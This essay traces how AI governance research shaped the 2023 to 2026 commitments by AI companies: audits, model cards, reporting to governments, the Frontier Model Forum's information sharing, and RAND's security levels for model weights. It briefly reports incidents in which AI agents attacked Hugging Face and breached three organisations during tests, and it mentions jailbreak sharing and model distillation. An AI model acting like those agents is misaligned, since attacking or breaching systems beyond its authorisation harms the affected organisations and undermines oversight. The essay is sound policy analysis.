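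On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

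An external auditor is much closer to what Raji and Mökander wanted than the "independent domain experts" of 2023. But the summer's incidents explain the timing of Amodei's essay better than their papers do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. Amodei's essay followed less than three weeks later, whereas the academic proposals had been available for more than three years.

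Research may still have influenced what the companies promised. Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits the sequence well, since the proposals for outside audits were fairly finished before the crisis. But the same sequence would have occurred if nobody involved had read them. Listed American companies already have internal controls over their accounts, an external auditor and an audit committee on the board, so all three elements in the accord could have come from ordinary corporate practice. Raji and colleagues had also drawn on financial auditing, so it may be a common source for the research and the accord. Embedded evaluators also have a precedent outside AI research, since American regulators station examiners at the largest banks.

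The evidence therefore suggests that the September 2026 commitments were more likely a response to the incidents than a delayed result of research. METR and similar groups may have mattered more than the audit literature, because they had shown companies what outside testers could do. A draft of the accord, or an account from someone who helped write Amodei's pledge, could change this assessment.

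Embedding evaluators in companies could solve the access problem, which Raji and colleagues considered the greatest weakness of AI auditing, but it could also make the evaluators less independent. Raji and colleagues cite a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. In another, credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with their clients. An evaluator who spends a year inside a company will understand its models better than a visitor would, but may become reluctant to embarrass colleagues. Rotating evaluators might help, though the evidence from financial auditing is mixed. The randomised trial of environmental auditors gives stronger support for paying evaluators from a common fund, so that their income does not depend on the company they are judging.

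## Information sharing and public reporting

Few outsiders test a model before its release, so most people depend on what the company chooses to tell them. A company can warn its rivals about a threat, brief a government on a model it is still training, or publish a report when it releases one. The second White House commitment covers sharing with both rivals and governments, and the sixth covers reports to the public. These practices have different origins and risks. Sharing information with rivals may break competition law, and publishing too much about a dangerous capability may help somebody use it.

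### Reports to the public

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that a developer publishes with a trained model to explain its intended uses, performance and limitations. Under the sixth White House commitment, companies agreed to publish similar information, including effects on fairness and bias. They need to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only where they can do so responsibly.

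Some companies were already publishing such reports when they signed. The GPT-4 System Card was one, and the UK government wrote in October 2023 that frontier developers already used model cards. It is therefore most likely that researchers gave companies a format years earlier, the companies adapted it, and officials then wrote the companies' practice into the pledge. The British text still uses the researchers' term, while the White House wrote of "transparency reports".

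The British document suggests removing details from public reports if they would expose a model's weaknesses, spread dangerous capabilities or reveal commercial secrets, and giving the government the full version. It also suggests that a panel of independent experts could oversee a company's decisions about what to withhold. Without such oversight, readers can't tell whether a company left something out to protect the public or itself. The White House text has no equivalent panel, so each company decides for itself what it can responsibly disclose.

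### A reporting scheme for the British government

Governments can receive information earlier than the public, including information that would be unsafe to publish. Mulani and Whittlestone set out a way to do this in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which GovAI published on its research blog in June 2023. Three companies promised the UK government early access to their models the same week. Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

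They argued that the government could not see advances in AI coming and so kept reacting in a hurry, as it had after the launch of ChatGPT. Public information was also getting scarcer. Companies had usually disclosed a large model's design and the computing power used to train it, but OpenAI withheld both for GPT-4. Early access to models would only partly solve this problem. Officials lacked the skills to run some of the companies' tests, and using a finished model does not reveal everything about how the company made it. Access at that stage also comes too late to give much warning.

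Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary pilot in which companies would send "training run reports" to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Each report would cover the model's compute and the company's tests of it, including tests for hacking, weapon design and self-proliferation. Companies would submit a first version before training and add to it during training, before release and after release. The pilot would cover only models above some level of compute or general ability.

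A policy manager and two technical experts would study the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and security officials. The experts could be temporarily seconded from other organisations, and GovAI offered to help arrange this.

The scheme could backfire if companies stopped running tests that might produce embarrassing results. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested promising companies that officials would use the information only in specified ways, and perhaps protecting them from legal liability. Leaks were the other main risk, since a rival or a criminal could exploit the reports. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a small unit with strict security was unlikely to leak, but recognised that companies would need convincing.

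### How closely the British list matches

Four months later the UK government published its own list of what companies could report.

| Subject | Mulani and Whittlestone, June 2023 | UK government, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Before and during training, before and after release | Before and during training, at release |
| Notice | A month before training and before release, if possible | Absent |
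| Compute | Amount used and training time | Maximum amount planned |
| Source of compute | Physical location and provider | Location and provider |
| Chips | Number, type and networking | Absent |
| Training data | Absent | Included |
| Tests | Results, scope and the parties involved | Plans, predictions, results, and testers' expertise and access |
| Case for going ahead | Absent | Why the risk of training is acceptable, with evidence from smaller models |
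| Recipient | One office | Central government, regulators and security agencies |

The closest match in wording concerns the source of the compute. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted companies to report its "physical location and provider", and the government suggested they share "its location and who provides it". An official with a general interest in compute might ask only how much a company planned to use, so this shared detail is some evidence of a connection. The sequence of reports is also similar, although the government left out the separate report after release and relied on incident reports for ongoing problems.

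Both features have other possible sources. In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the government had already suggested monitoring compute and perhaps requiring companies to report on models above a certain size. Mulani and Whittlestone quote that passage, so on this point officials influenced the researchers first. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including Whittlestone, had recommended testing models at much the same stages. The drafters could have taken the stages from either text.

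Under the most demanding item on the British list, a company would explain to the government before training why the run "does not impose unacceptable risk". The proposal has no such item. Mulani and Whittlestone mainly wanted to help officials see what was coming, whereas here a company would have to defend its decision to go ahead. This is closer to the approach of Shevlane and colleagues, who had wanted developers to look for warning signs in small models before starting a large run.

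The evidence of contact between researchers and officials is better here than for any item on the White House list. Mulani and Whittlestone interviewed company staff and officials from several departments, including the Office for Artificial Intelligence. The government later thanked both GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for their help, though it named neither author and did not cite the proposal. Ideas could have passed in both directions during the interviews, because a recommendation in the proposal may have come from what officials said they lacked.

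Others also called for more disclosure to government. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in *Regulating AI in the UK* that government and regulators had limited information about these models. The government thanked that institute too. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in an interview that he wanted government to have much more insight into companies like his. These statements could explain why officials wanted reports, but not why the list takes the form it does.

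The proposal probably contributed to the British list. The shared detail about compute, the staged reports and the documented contact support one another, although they are not fully independent. The match is closer than for red-teaming or bounties. However, the authors' organisations may have contributed more through comments on drafts than through the published post. A copy of those comments would settle much of the question.

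### What Seoul left undefined

The companies at Seoul did not adopt the British list. In paragraph I they promised to assess risks "before and during training", as appropriate. Under paragraph VII they should share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the question in its title, which these two paragraphs leave open.

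Read literally, the two paragraphs don't require a company to tell anyone that it has started training a model. A general description of its procedures might satisfy both.

Belfield proposed that before a large training run companies could disclose:

- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute and a description of the training data
- the expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold
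- how the company will watch for dangers during training
- the location, owner, size and energy source of the computers
- the security measures in place
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Much of this repeats the British list, but Belfield also argued that the items are more useful together. Scaling laws are observed relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. If a company reported a very long training run on a great deal of data but predicted only modest abilities, officials could ask why the figures did not fit. If it named its outside testers in advance, others could later check whether those testers had received the promised time. These checks would partly address the problem of unaudited reports by exposing careless or inconsistent claims. However, a company that wanted to mislead could make its figures agree, and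 general scaling laws are a poor guide to whether a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

Belfield answered the complaint that reporting is a burden by arguing that companies must already hold this information to plan a training run, and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of the run itself. This is convincing for dates and compute. Commercial secrecy is a harder objection, because training dates and compute can reveal a company's release plans and costs to its rivals. On security, Belfield was clear that a company could say publicly that its protections were adequate and give the details only to its government. But for most of the commercially sensitive items, he set out the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure without deciding between them, so who should learn what remains partly unsettled.

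The commitments refer to companies' home governments. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American and none was British, so the British government, which had published the most detailed list, had no clear claim to the reports. Some binding rules imposed similar requirements. Belfield cites reporting requirements under President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, and the documentation that companies must provide under the EU's AI Act.

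### Why rivals hesitate to talk

Sharing information between companies can conflict with competition law, because officials may suspect that rivals who meet about safety could also use the meeting to coordinate release dates or prices. Reporting to governments mostly avoids this problem. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined the conflict two years before the White House commitments.

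They concentrated on the European Union, whose rules apply to foreign companies that do business there. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict or distort competition. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and then face private lawsuits that may cost far more. Even if no authority investigated, uncertainty about the law could deter companies from cooperating.

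Hua and Belfield studied fourteen forms of cooperation, including sharing information and setting common standards. They concluded that companies could avoid serious legal trouble by designing them carefully, or could rely on an exemption for agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. They thought safety cooperation could benefit every company involved, since shared incident reports and common safety benchmarks could also build customers' trust.

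Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease the worry about antitrust (competition) law. But by their own terms, the commitments are consistent with existing laws, and they grant no exemption from them. A later article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described AI companies' continued fear that working together on safety would bring scrutiny from the Justice Department or the FTC, and cited Anthropic's request for clearer rules.

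### From commitment 2 to the Frontier Model Forum

In the second commitment, each company promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The White House wrote that this body "can facilitate" information sharing about new capabilities and threats, so a company could join one without promising to disclose any particular finding.

Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the joint launch statement, listed three areas of work for the first year: best practices, safety research, and information sharing among companies and governments. The statement borrows heavily from the White House text. It gives the same examples of society's greatest challenges, in the same words and order, and also uses "frontier" only for models that exceed the best existing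 ones.

The four companies were probably planning the Forum while they negotiated the commitments, since such large companies could hardly have agreed on a new organisation's aims and membership rules in the five days between the commitments and the Forum's launch. The phrase "forum or mechanism" may therefore describe something they had already offered to build, rather than a promise that led them to create the Forum. In that case, the companies influenced the White House as well as being influenced by it.

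Research could have contributed through company staff. Hua and Belfield cite a 2019 paper on cooperation in AI development by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. Brundage worked at OpenAI and Askell had moved from there to Anthropic, so people at two of the Forum's founding companies knew the argument well. Computer security is at least as plausible a source, since its specialists had long exchanged warnings about threats and the launch statement promised to follow their responsible disclosure practices.

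### What members share

The Forum took another twenty months to produce a formal agreement. On 28 March 2025 it reported, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, that all its members had signed. Staff had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. Before that, the Forum had shared some findings more informally. For instance, it alerted researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

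The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes nine permitted uses for the information members receive, including improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. These limits should make it harder to use a safety warning for commercial gain. A competition lawyer would recommend them anyway, so they are weak evidence that anyone drew on Hua and Belfield's paper.

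By May 2026, Amazon and Meta had joined the Forum's four founders, bringing it to six members. Neither Inflection, the only other White House signatory of July 2023, nor xAI was a member. The British document had warned against giving some firms privileged access to information that brings a competitive advantage, and an exchange open only to members carries that risk. The Forum plans to pilot sharing information with other frontier companies.

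Governments are also outside the arrangement. The Forum's founders gave it a mandate to include them, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with them. Companies deal with governments separately. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a US House subcommittee in June that many developers had voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. Mulani and Whittlestone had raised a similar concern about assurances three years earlier.

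The Forum also argues that sharing information through such a body should not trigger a legal duty to report an incident, because companies would then share less. The concern is reasonable, but the argument also suits members who would prefer to keep their problems among themselves. When the Forum began, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby* (Confino, 2023) treated it as a trade organisation that would try to shape regulation. Meserole says the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

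Outsiders have little way to judge how well the exchange works. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Three months later the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither document gives the number of warnings or an example of a flaw that a company fixed in response to one. The agreement is not public. A commenter on an online forum complained about this in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* and could not tell how anyone would enforce the agreement.

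Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a jailbreak shows others how to use it. But the Forum could publish yearly totals for each kind of warning, or the typical time between a warning and a fix, without helping attackers. Readers still could not tell from those figures whether a member had withheld its most serious findings. To check that, someone with access to the companies' internal records would have to compare what each company knew with what it told the others.

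## Protecting model weights, where much of the research came after the pledge

Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another about threats, including attempts to steal a model. Companies had promised to guard against such theft in the third White House commitment. Researchers had published little on how to do this before July 2023, and RAND's detailed work came out afterwards, so policy may have influenced research on this subject more than the reverse.

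### What a thief gains

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. If someone steals the weights, the company cannot recall the copy. The thief can run the model elsewhere without these controls, and can train it further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief would also need the model's architecture (its structure before training), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

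RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. An engineer can remember an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file.

### What the companies promised

Under the third commitment, companies treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". They agreed to:

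- limit access to people whose jobs require it
- run a robust programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might leak the weights, in line with the protection of their most valuable trade secrets
- store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment"

The drafters did not specify how many people could have access to the weights, or which attackers a company should be able to stop. The scope clause also applies here, so on a literal reading the companies did not promise to protect the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 2, though they had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

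The pledge leaves companies free to publish weights on purpose, as Meta did with Llama 2. In its summary, the White House wrote that companies would release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the announcement did not explain how a company should decide.

Some developers doubted that secrecy was worthwhile. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face argued that openness usually makes software more secure because anyone can inspect it. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to worry about leaks, since capable models were already public. In reply to the comparison with open software, Heather Frase of CSET said that the software's users bear most of the risk themselves, whereas open weights can harm people who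 never downloaded them, such as victims of deepfake scams. Falcon's objection is strong for models no better than the public ones, but weaker against the pledge, which covers only models beyond the frontier of the day.

### Warnings before July 2023

More than a year before the pledge, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) warned that governments would try to steal advanced AI. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Lennart Heim worked at GovAI. They were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI with broad abilities at or above human level. A state might want it for military or economic advantage, or fear that a rival would get it first. Even a mistaken belief in its value could lead a state to attack.

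AI companies are hard to defend against such an attacker because they depend on so many people and so much software. The paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and each developer had a laptop and some access to the models. The Linux kernel, one component among many, has more than 20 million lines of code. People are often easier to attack than software. In 2020 hackers, probably teenagers, took over prominent Twitter accounts by manipulating a few employees. Ladish and Heim thought defending an AI project against ordinary criminals was difficult, and defending it against a state was extremely difficult.

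The post matches the pledge only loosely. It recommends background checks, staff training and strong authentication, but it emphasises awareness of the threat "rather than any specific control" and does not single out weights. Shevlane and colleagues came closer to the pledge when they advised guarding risky models against a company's own staff. Their advice may have reached the White House through the companies where most of these researchers worked.

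In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, leaked online after Meta had shared them only with approved researchers. Officials now had a real case to point to, and they may also have learned the word "weights" from it. The pledge's stated aim is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", a phrase that fits a leak at least as well as espionage.

That spring, General Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a House subcommittee that the agency had urged American companies to secure their AI intellectual property because it "will be a target of our adversaries", according to Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023). Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, also warned that countries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

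At the end of April, technology executives invited Anne Neuberger to a private meeting during a cybersecurity conference in San Francisco. FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting* reports that they discussed new cybersecurity risks from AI, but does not mention weights. About a week later, Vice President Harris met the chief executives, and protecting AI systems from malicious actors was one of the three main topics.

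Neuberger also connects the NSA to the White House. She ran the agency's cybersecurity organisation, according to the Milken Institute's *Anne Neuberger*, and later helped write the executive order on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules Can Draw on Approach to Cyber, White House Adviser Says* (2024).

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND published an interim report on protecting model weights in October 2023 and the final version in May 2024. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They also searched for real cases of each kind of attack.

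"Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal weights or help with a theft, in nine categories. An attacker might exploit a software flaw, trick an employee into revealing a password, tamper with equipment before the company buys it, or get an accomplice hired. Some methods are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Excellent protection against one method does little to stop an attacker who chooses another.

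RAND then sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and skill. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each group was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. The scores are rough averages, and the experts disagreed much more about powerful states than about ordinary criminals. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for the two strongest groups, so a company that prepares for criminals may overlook those methods.

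Each security level (SL) describes the protection needed against one of the five groups.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, all copies monitored, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, an insider threat programme |
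| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The White House pledge does not correspond to any single one of these levels. Limiting people's access to what their jobs require is part of SL1, while an insider threat programme first appears at SL3. An "appropriately secure environment" could mean any of the five. A company could therefore keep the pledge with far less protection than it would need against a determined state.

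No company could achieve SL5 in 2024. RAND judged that no company could use the products then available to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts also disagreed about what the higher levels should contain. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the system. If the weights fill one terabyte and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, a thief would have to copy continuously for more than eleven days, which gives the company time to notice. Critics replied that such limits were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

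### Copying a model without stealing the file

One of RAND's 38 methods, distillation, does not require access to the weights. The attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the copies can appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost and may lack their safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

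In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had distilled American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Two of the six, MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), had signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to protect their own weights.

The protections in the third White House commitment do little against distillation, because the attacker can use the model like any other customer. They are also poorly suited to preventing theft of the know-how behind a model. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that employees can give away some of this knowledge in a brief conversation. Companies would need other defences, such as restricting suspicious accounts and limiting what staff discuss.

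### Whether the pledge led to the research

RAND partly credited policy for its work, writing in the report's summary that "growing policy discussions" and public interest had shown that developers and policymakers needed a shared language for security. RAND also thanked Neuberger in the acknowledgements, so at least one White House official contributed to the research.

This evidence doesn't show that the July pledge prompted the project. The interim report came out only three months later, and the researchers may have started before the pledge. The LLaMA leak and the success of ChatGPT gave them reasons to study the subject even without the pledge. Heim, who had written about AI security in 2022, also helped review the report.

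There is better evidence that RAND filled a gap in company policies. By May 2024 several companies had published safety frameworks, but RAND found that these still lacked concrete security plans. It offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. A company that adopts them can specify SL3 for a model, for instance, and outsiders can look up what that should involve.

The levels have since become common vocabulary among specialists. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, assumed that most of the audience had read the report and guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. Companies do not publish enough for outsiders to check this guess. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, describes the SL5 Task Force, a group trying to turn the highest level into a standard companies can adopt.

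Some people who promote the levels also have a commercial interest in them. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, runs the AI security company Irregular, which presents the research on its website in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Companies that sell security benefit when their customers aim for higher levels, though this is no reason to reject the levels.

RAND seems to have had no effect on the wording of the government pledges. The companies at Seoul repeated the heading of the July 2023 commitment without adding a security level. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter that introduced the final report, came out nine days after the Seoul announcement. Drafters could have used the report's interim version, but nothing in the unchanged wording suggests that they did.

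### Security agencies and commercial interest

Commercial interest is a good explanation for why the companies agreed. Their weights are among their most valuable assets, and the pledge committed them to much the same care as they gave other trade secrets. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time protecting the file that holds Claude's weights. He said Anthropic was much more concerned about dangerous people getting the technology than about its commercial value. Both motives call for the same security measures, so the company's behaviour can't show which one matters more.

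Commercial interest only partly explains why the government wanted a pledge. A company will pay to prevent its own losses, but other people may suffer most if a thief misuses the model. Companies may also underestimate the danger. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) said American AI developers are often relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

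The security agencies had the experience and the motive. Nakasone's warning came months before the pledge and used the same language of intellectual property. Officials also knew insider threat programmes, because a 2011 executive order requires them at US agencies with classified computer networks. The NSA took up the problem before RAND published its interim report. In September 2023 it announced a centre for AI security, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The centre's remit included the theft of intellectual property, according to Axios' *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023).

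Together, security agencies and commercial interest explain the third commitment better than governance research does. But they don't fully explain why the pledge is specifically about weights, because the officials' reported warnings concern intellectual property, models and systems in general. A company negotiator, an official who had followed the LLaMA leak, or a researcher may have chosen the narrower target.

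Slides or notes from the government's 2023 security briefings for AI companies could settle much of this. If they recommended restricting access to weights and setting up insider threat programmes, they would be close to conclusive evidence that the pledge came from the agencies. Company security policies from before July 2023 would show whether the pledge merely described existing practice. A draft or briefing that RAND gave the White House before the pledge would make the case that research influenced it much stronger. RAND could help by disclosing when the project began and when its researchers first spoke to Neuberger.

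## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the October 2023 processes document

The British government left better records of which researchers it worked with than the White House, which never said which researchers, if any, had helped with its list of commitments. In 2023 the British government announced which AI researchers it was hiring and which organisations it was working with, and it thanked outside contributors at the end of the UK processes document.

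### A research team inside a ministry

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million of initial funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Part of the original plan was to help Britain build and use foundation models, which are large models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. In June Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became the Taskforce's chair. The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Hogarth reported to both the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

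By September the main aim was to test models for dangers. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce: first progress report* (2023), Hogarth described the mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most capable models. He wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework". The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, the day the report came out.

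Hogarth measured progress by adding up the years that his researchers had worked on frontier AI. When he arrived, DSIT employed one such researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his doctorate in April to join. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and by 30 October it had 150, according to the department's *Frontier AI Taskforce: second progress report* (2023). The figure is a reasonable measure of hiring, but it doesn't show what the team had found out, and it is a poor measure of ability because ten people with three years each count as much as one person with thirty.

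The two reports announced four prominent recruits:

- Yarin Gal became research director and kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford.
- David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped to plan the research programme before the summit.
- Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing artificial general intelligence. Before that she had worked at GovAI.
- Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, had led the red-teaming event at DEF CON. She joined to work on harms to society, among other things.

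Other researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety research groups. Hogarth wrote that the government could not compete with AI companies on pay, so it had to attract people with its mission.

The Taskforce also worked with outside organisations. The September report named six: ARC Evals, RAND, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, the security firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, whose two founders came on secondment. Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Apollo Research and OpenMined had brought the total to eleven by the end of October. For the first day of the Bletchley summit, the research team and its partners prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

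On 26 October Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to continue the Taskforce's work, and several members of the Taskforce stayed on. In May 2024 the institute reported that it had appointed Leung as chief technology officer and had more than 30 researchers on its technical team.

### Who wrote the processes document

The UK government published the processes document the day after Sunak's announcement and named no individual author. The Taskforce belonged to the same department, worked with some of the same organisations, and had a chair who promoted the document in the accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, but these links don't establish that the Taskforce wrote it.

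However, Hogarth's second progress report, published three days later, does not list the document among the Taskforce's achievements. It covers hiring, partnerships, computing power and the summit demonstrations. It also distinguishes the Taskforce from the department's summit team, and the press release mentions a separate AI policy team. Civil servants on one of those teams probably drafted the document, perhaps with comments from Taskforce researchers.

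The government thanked nine organisations for contributing to the October 2023 processes document. Only two of them, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and RAND, were connected to the Taskforce's eleven partnerships. GovAI also contributed but was not on the Taskforce's list of partners.

This distinction limits what the Taskforce's appointments can show. Leung, for example, had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and parts of the processes document closely resemble that paper. If she had drafted those parts, she would have carried the research into policy herself. But DSIT announced her appointment after the document came out, and no published source connects her to the drafting. Gal and Krueger had joined by early September, so they could have commented on a draft, but their reported duties concerned the Taskforce's research.

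### What the acknowledgements and footnotes establish

The UK government thanked the nine organisations and four Oxford academics for contributions "including providing comments on drafts, discussing research questions, and suggesting practices". Besides ARC, RAND, GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CSET, the organisations were:

- the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI
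- the British Computer Society (BCS), a professional body
- the Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models

With the phrase "suggesting practices", the government credited outsiders with contributing some of the document's content as well as checking it. It also wrote that AI companies already used some of the practices, while academics and civil society were still considering others.

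Together these statements show that researchers were in contact with the drafters and contributed to the text, but not which practice came from which organisation. The acknowledgement covers all contributors together, so one organisation might have suggested ten practices while another corrected a paragraph. The companies also saw the document before publication and may have added or removed suggestions.

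GovAI reported that in 2023 it wrote several memos for British policymakers and supported DSIT with "implementation capacity through secondments", which suggests that the seconded staff helped to run things as well as give advice. GovAI did not name the people it sent or describe the memos, so neither can be matched to a passage in the document. Ben Clifford, one of its research scholars, worked with the government on the summit and the AI Safety Institute. GovAI staff also published suggestions for the summit and spoke at it.

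GovAI's relationship with British officials began before the summit. Its head of policy, Markus Anderljung, was on secondment to the Cabinet Office in 2022. He advised there on the UK's approach to regulating AI, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Markus Anderljung*. This makes it less likely that officials approached GovAI in late 2023 only to have it endorse a text they had already settled. The secondment also gave officials a chance to influence GovAI's research.

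Several of the nine organisations also share people, so the nine are not independent sources. In May 2024 GovAI's advisory board included Helen Toner of CSET, Tasha McCauley of RAND and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. GovAI's page *Jess Whittlestone* lists Whittlestone, the head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as an affiliate. If several of these organisations recommended the same practice, the drafters may have heard the same argument several times. The history of the period also comes partly from participants. In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, who all wrote for GovAI, describe the UK as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts.

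The footnotes are more precise than the acknowledgements, but there are only seven. One cites *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and 23 co-authors that proposed safety standards and possible licensing for the most capable models. The document cites it only for the point that some training data may make a model more dangerous. The footnote shows that someone involved in the document knew the paper, but not that the drafters took their main ideas from it.

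The government suggested that companies document their training data using emerging standards such as "datasheets for datasets". It attached another footnote to this recommendation, citing the paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that had proposed datasheets and a similar proposal by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman. This is the document's clearest case of a practice with a named research source. Gebru and Bender are prominent critics of the attention given to speculative dangers from AI, so the drafters also read work from outside the groups most worried about extreme risks.

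### Traces in the wording

Some phrases can also be traced to particular sources. The government suggested "structured transparency" to reduce the loss of privacy when companies monitor their users. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Andrew Trask, founder of OpenMined, and several researchers linked to GovAI, including its later director, Ben Garfinkel. It means arranging technology and rules so that someone can use information for one approved purpose without seeing the rest. For instance, a company might detect attempts to make weapons without letting its staff read every conversation.

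Few people outside that research community used the term in 2023, so its appearance is good evidence that the community influenced the text. The term could have come from GovAI, from OpenMined through the Taskforce, or from an official who had read the paper. But it concerns a minor suggestion, and deleting it would not have changed the document much.

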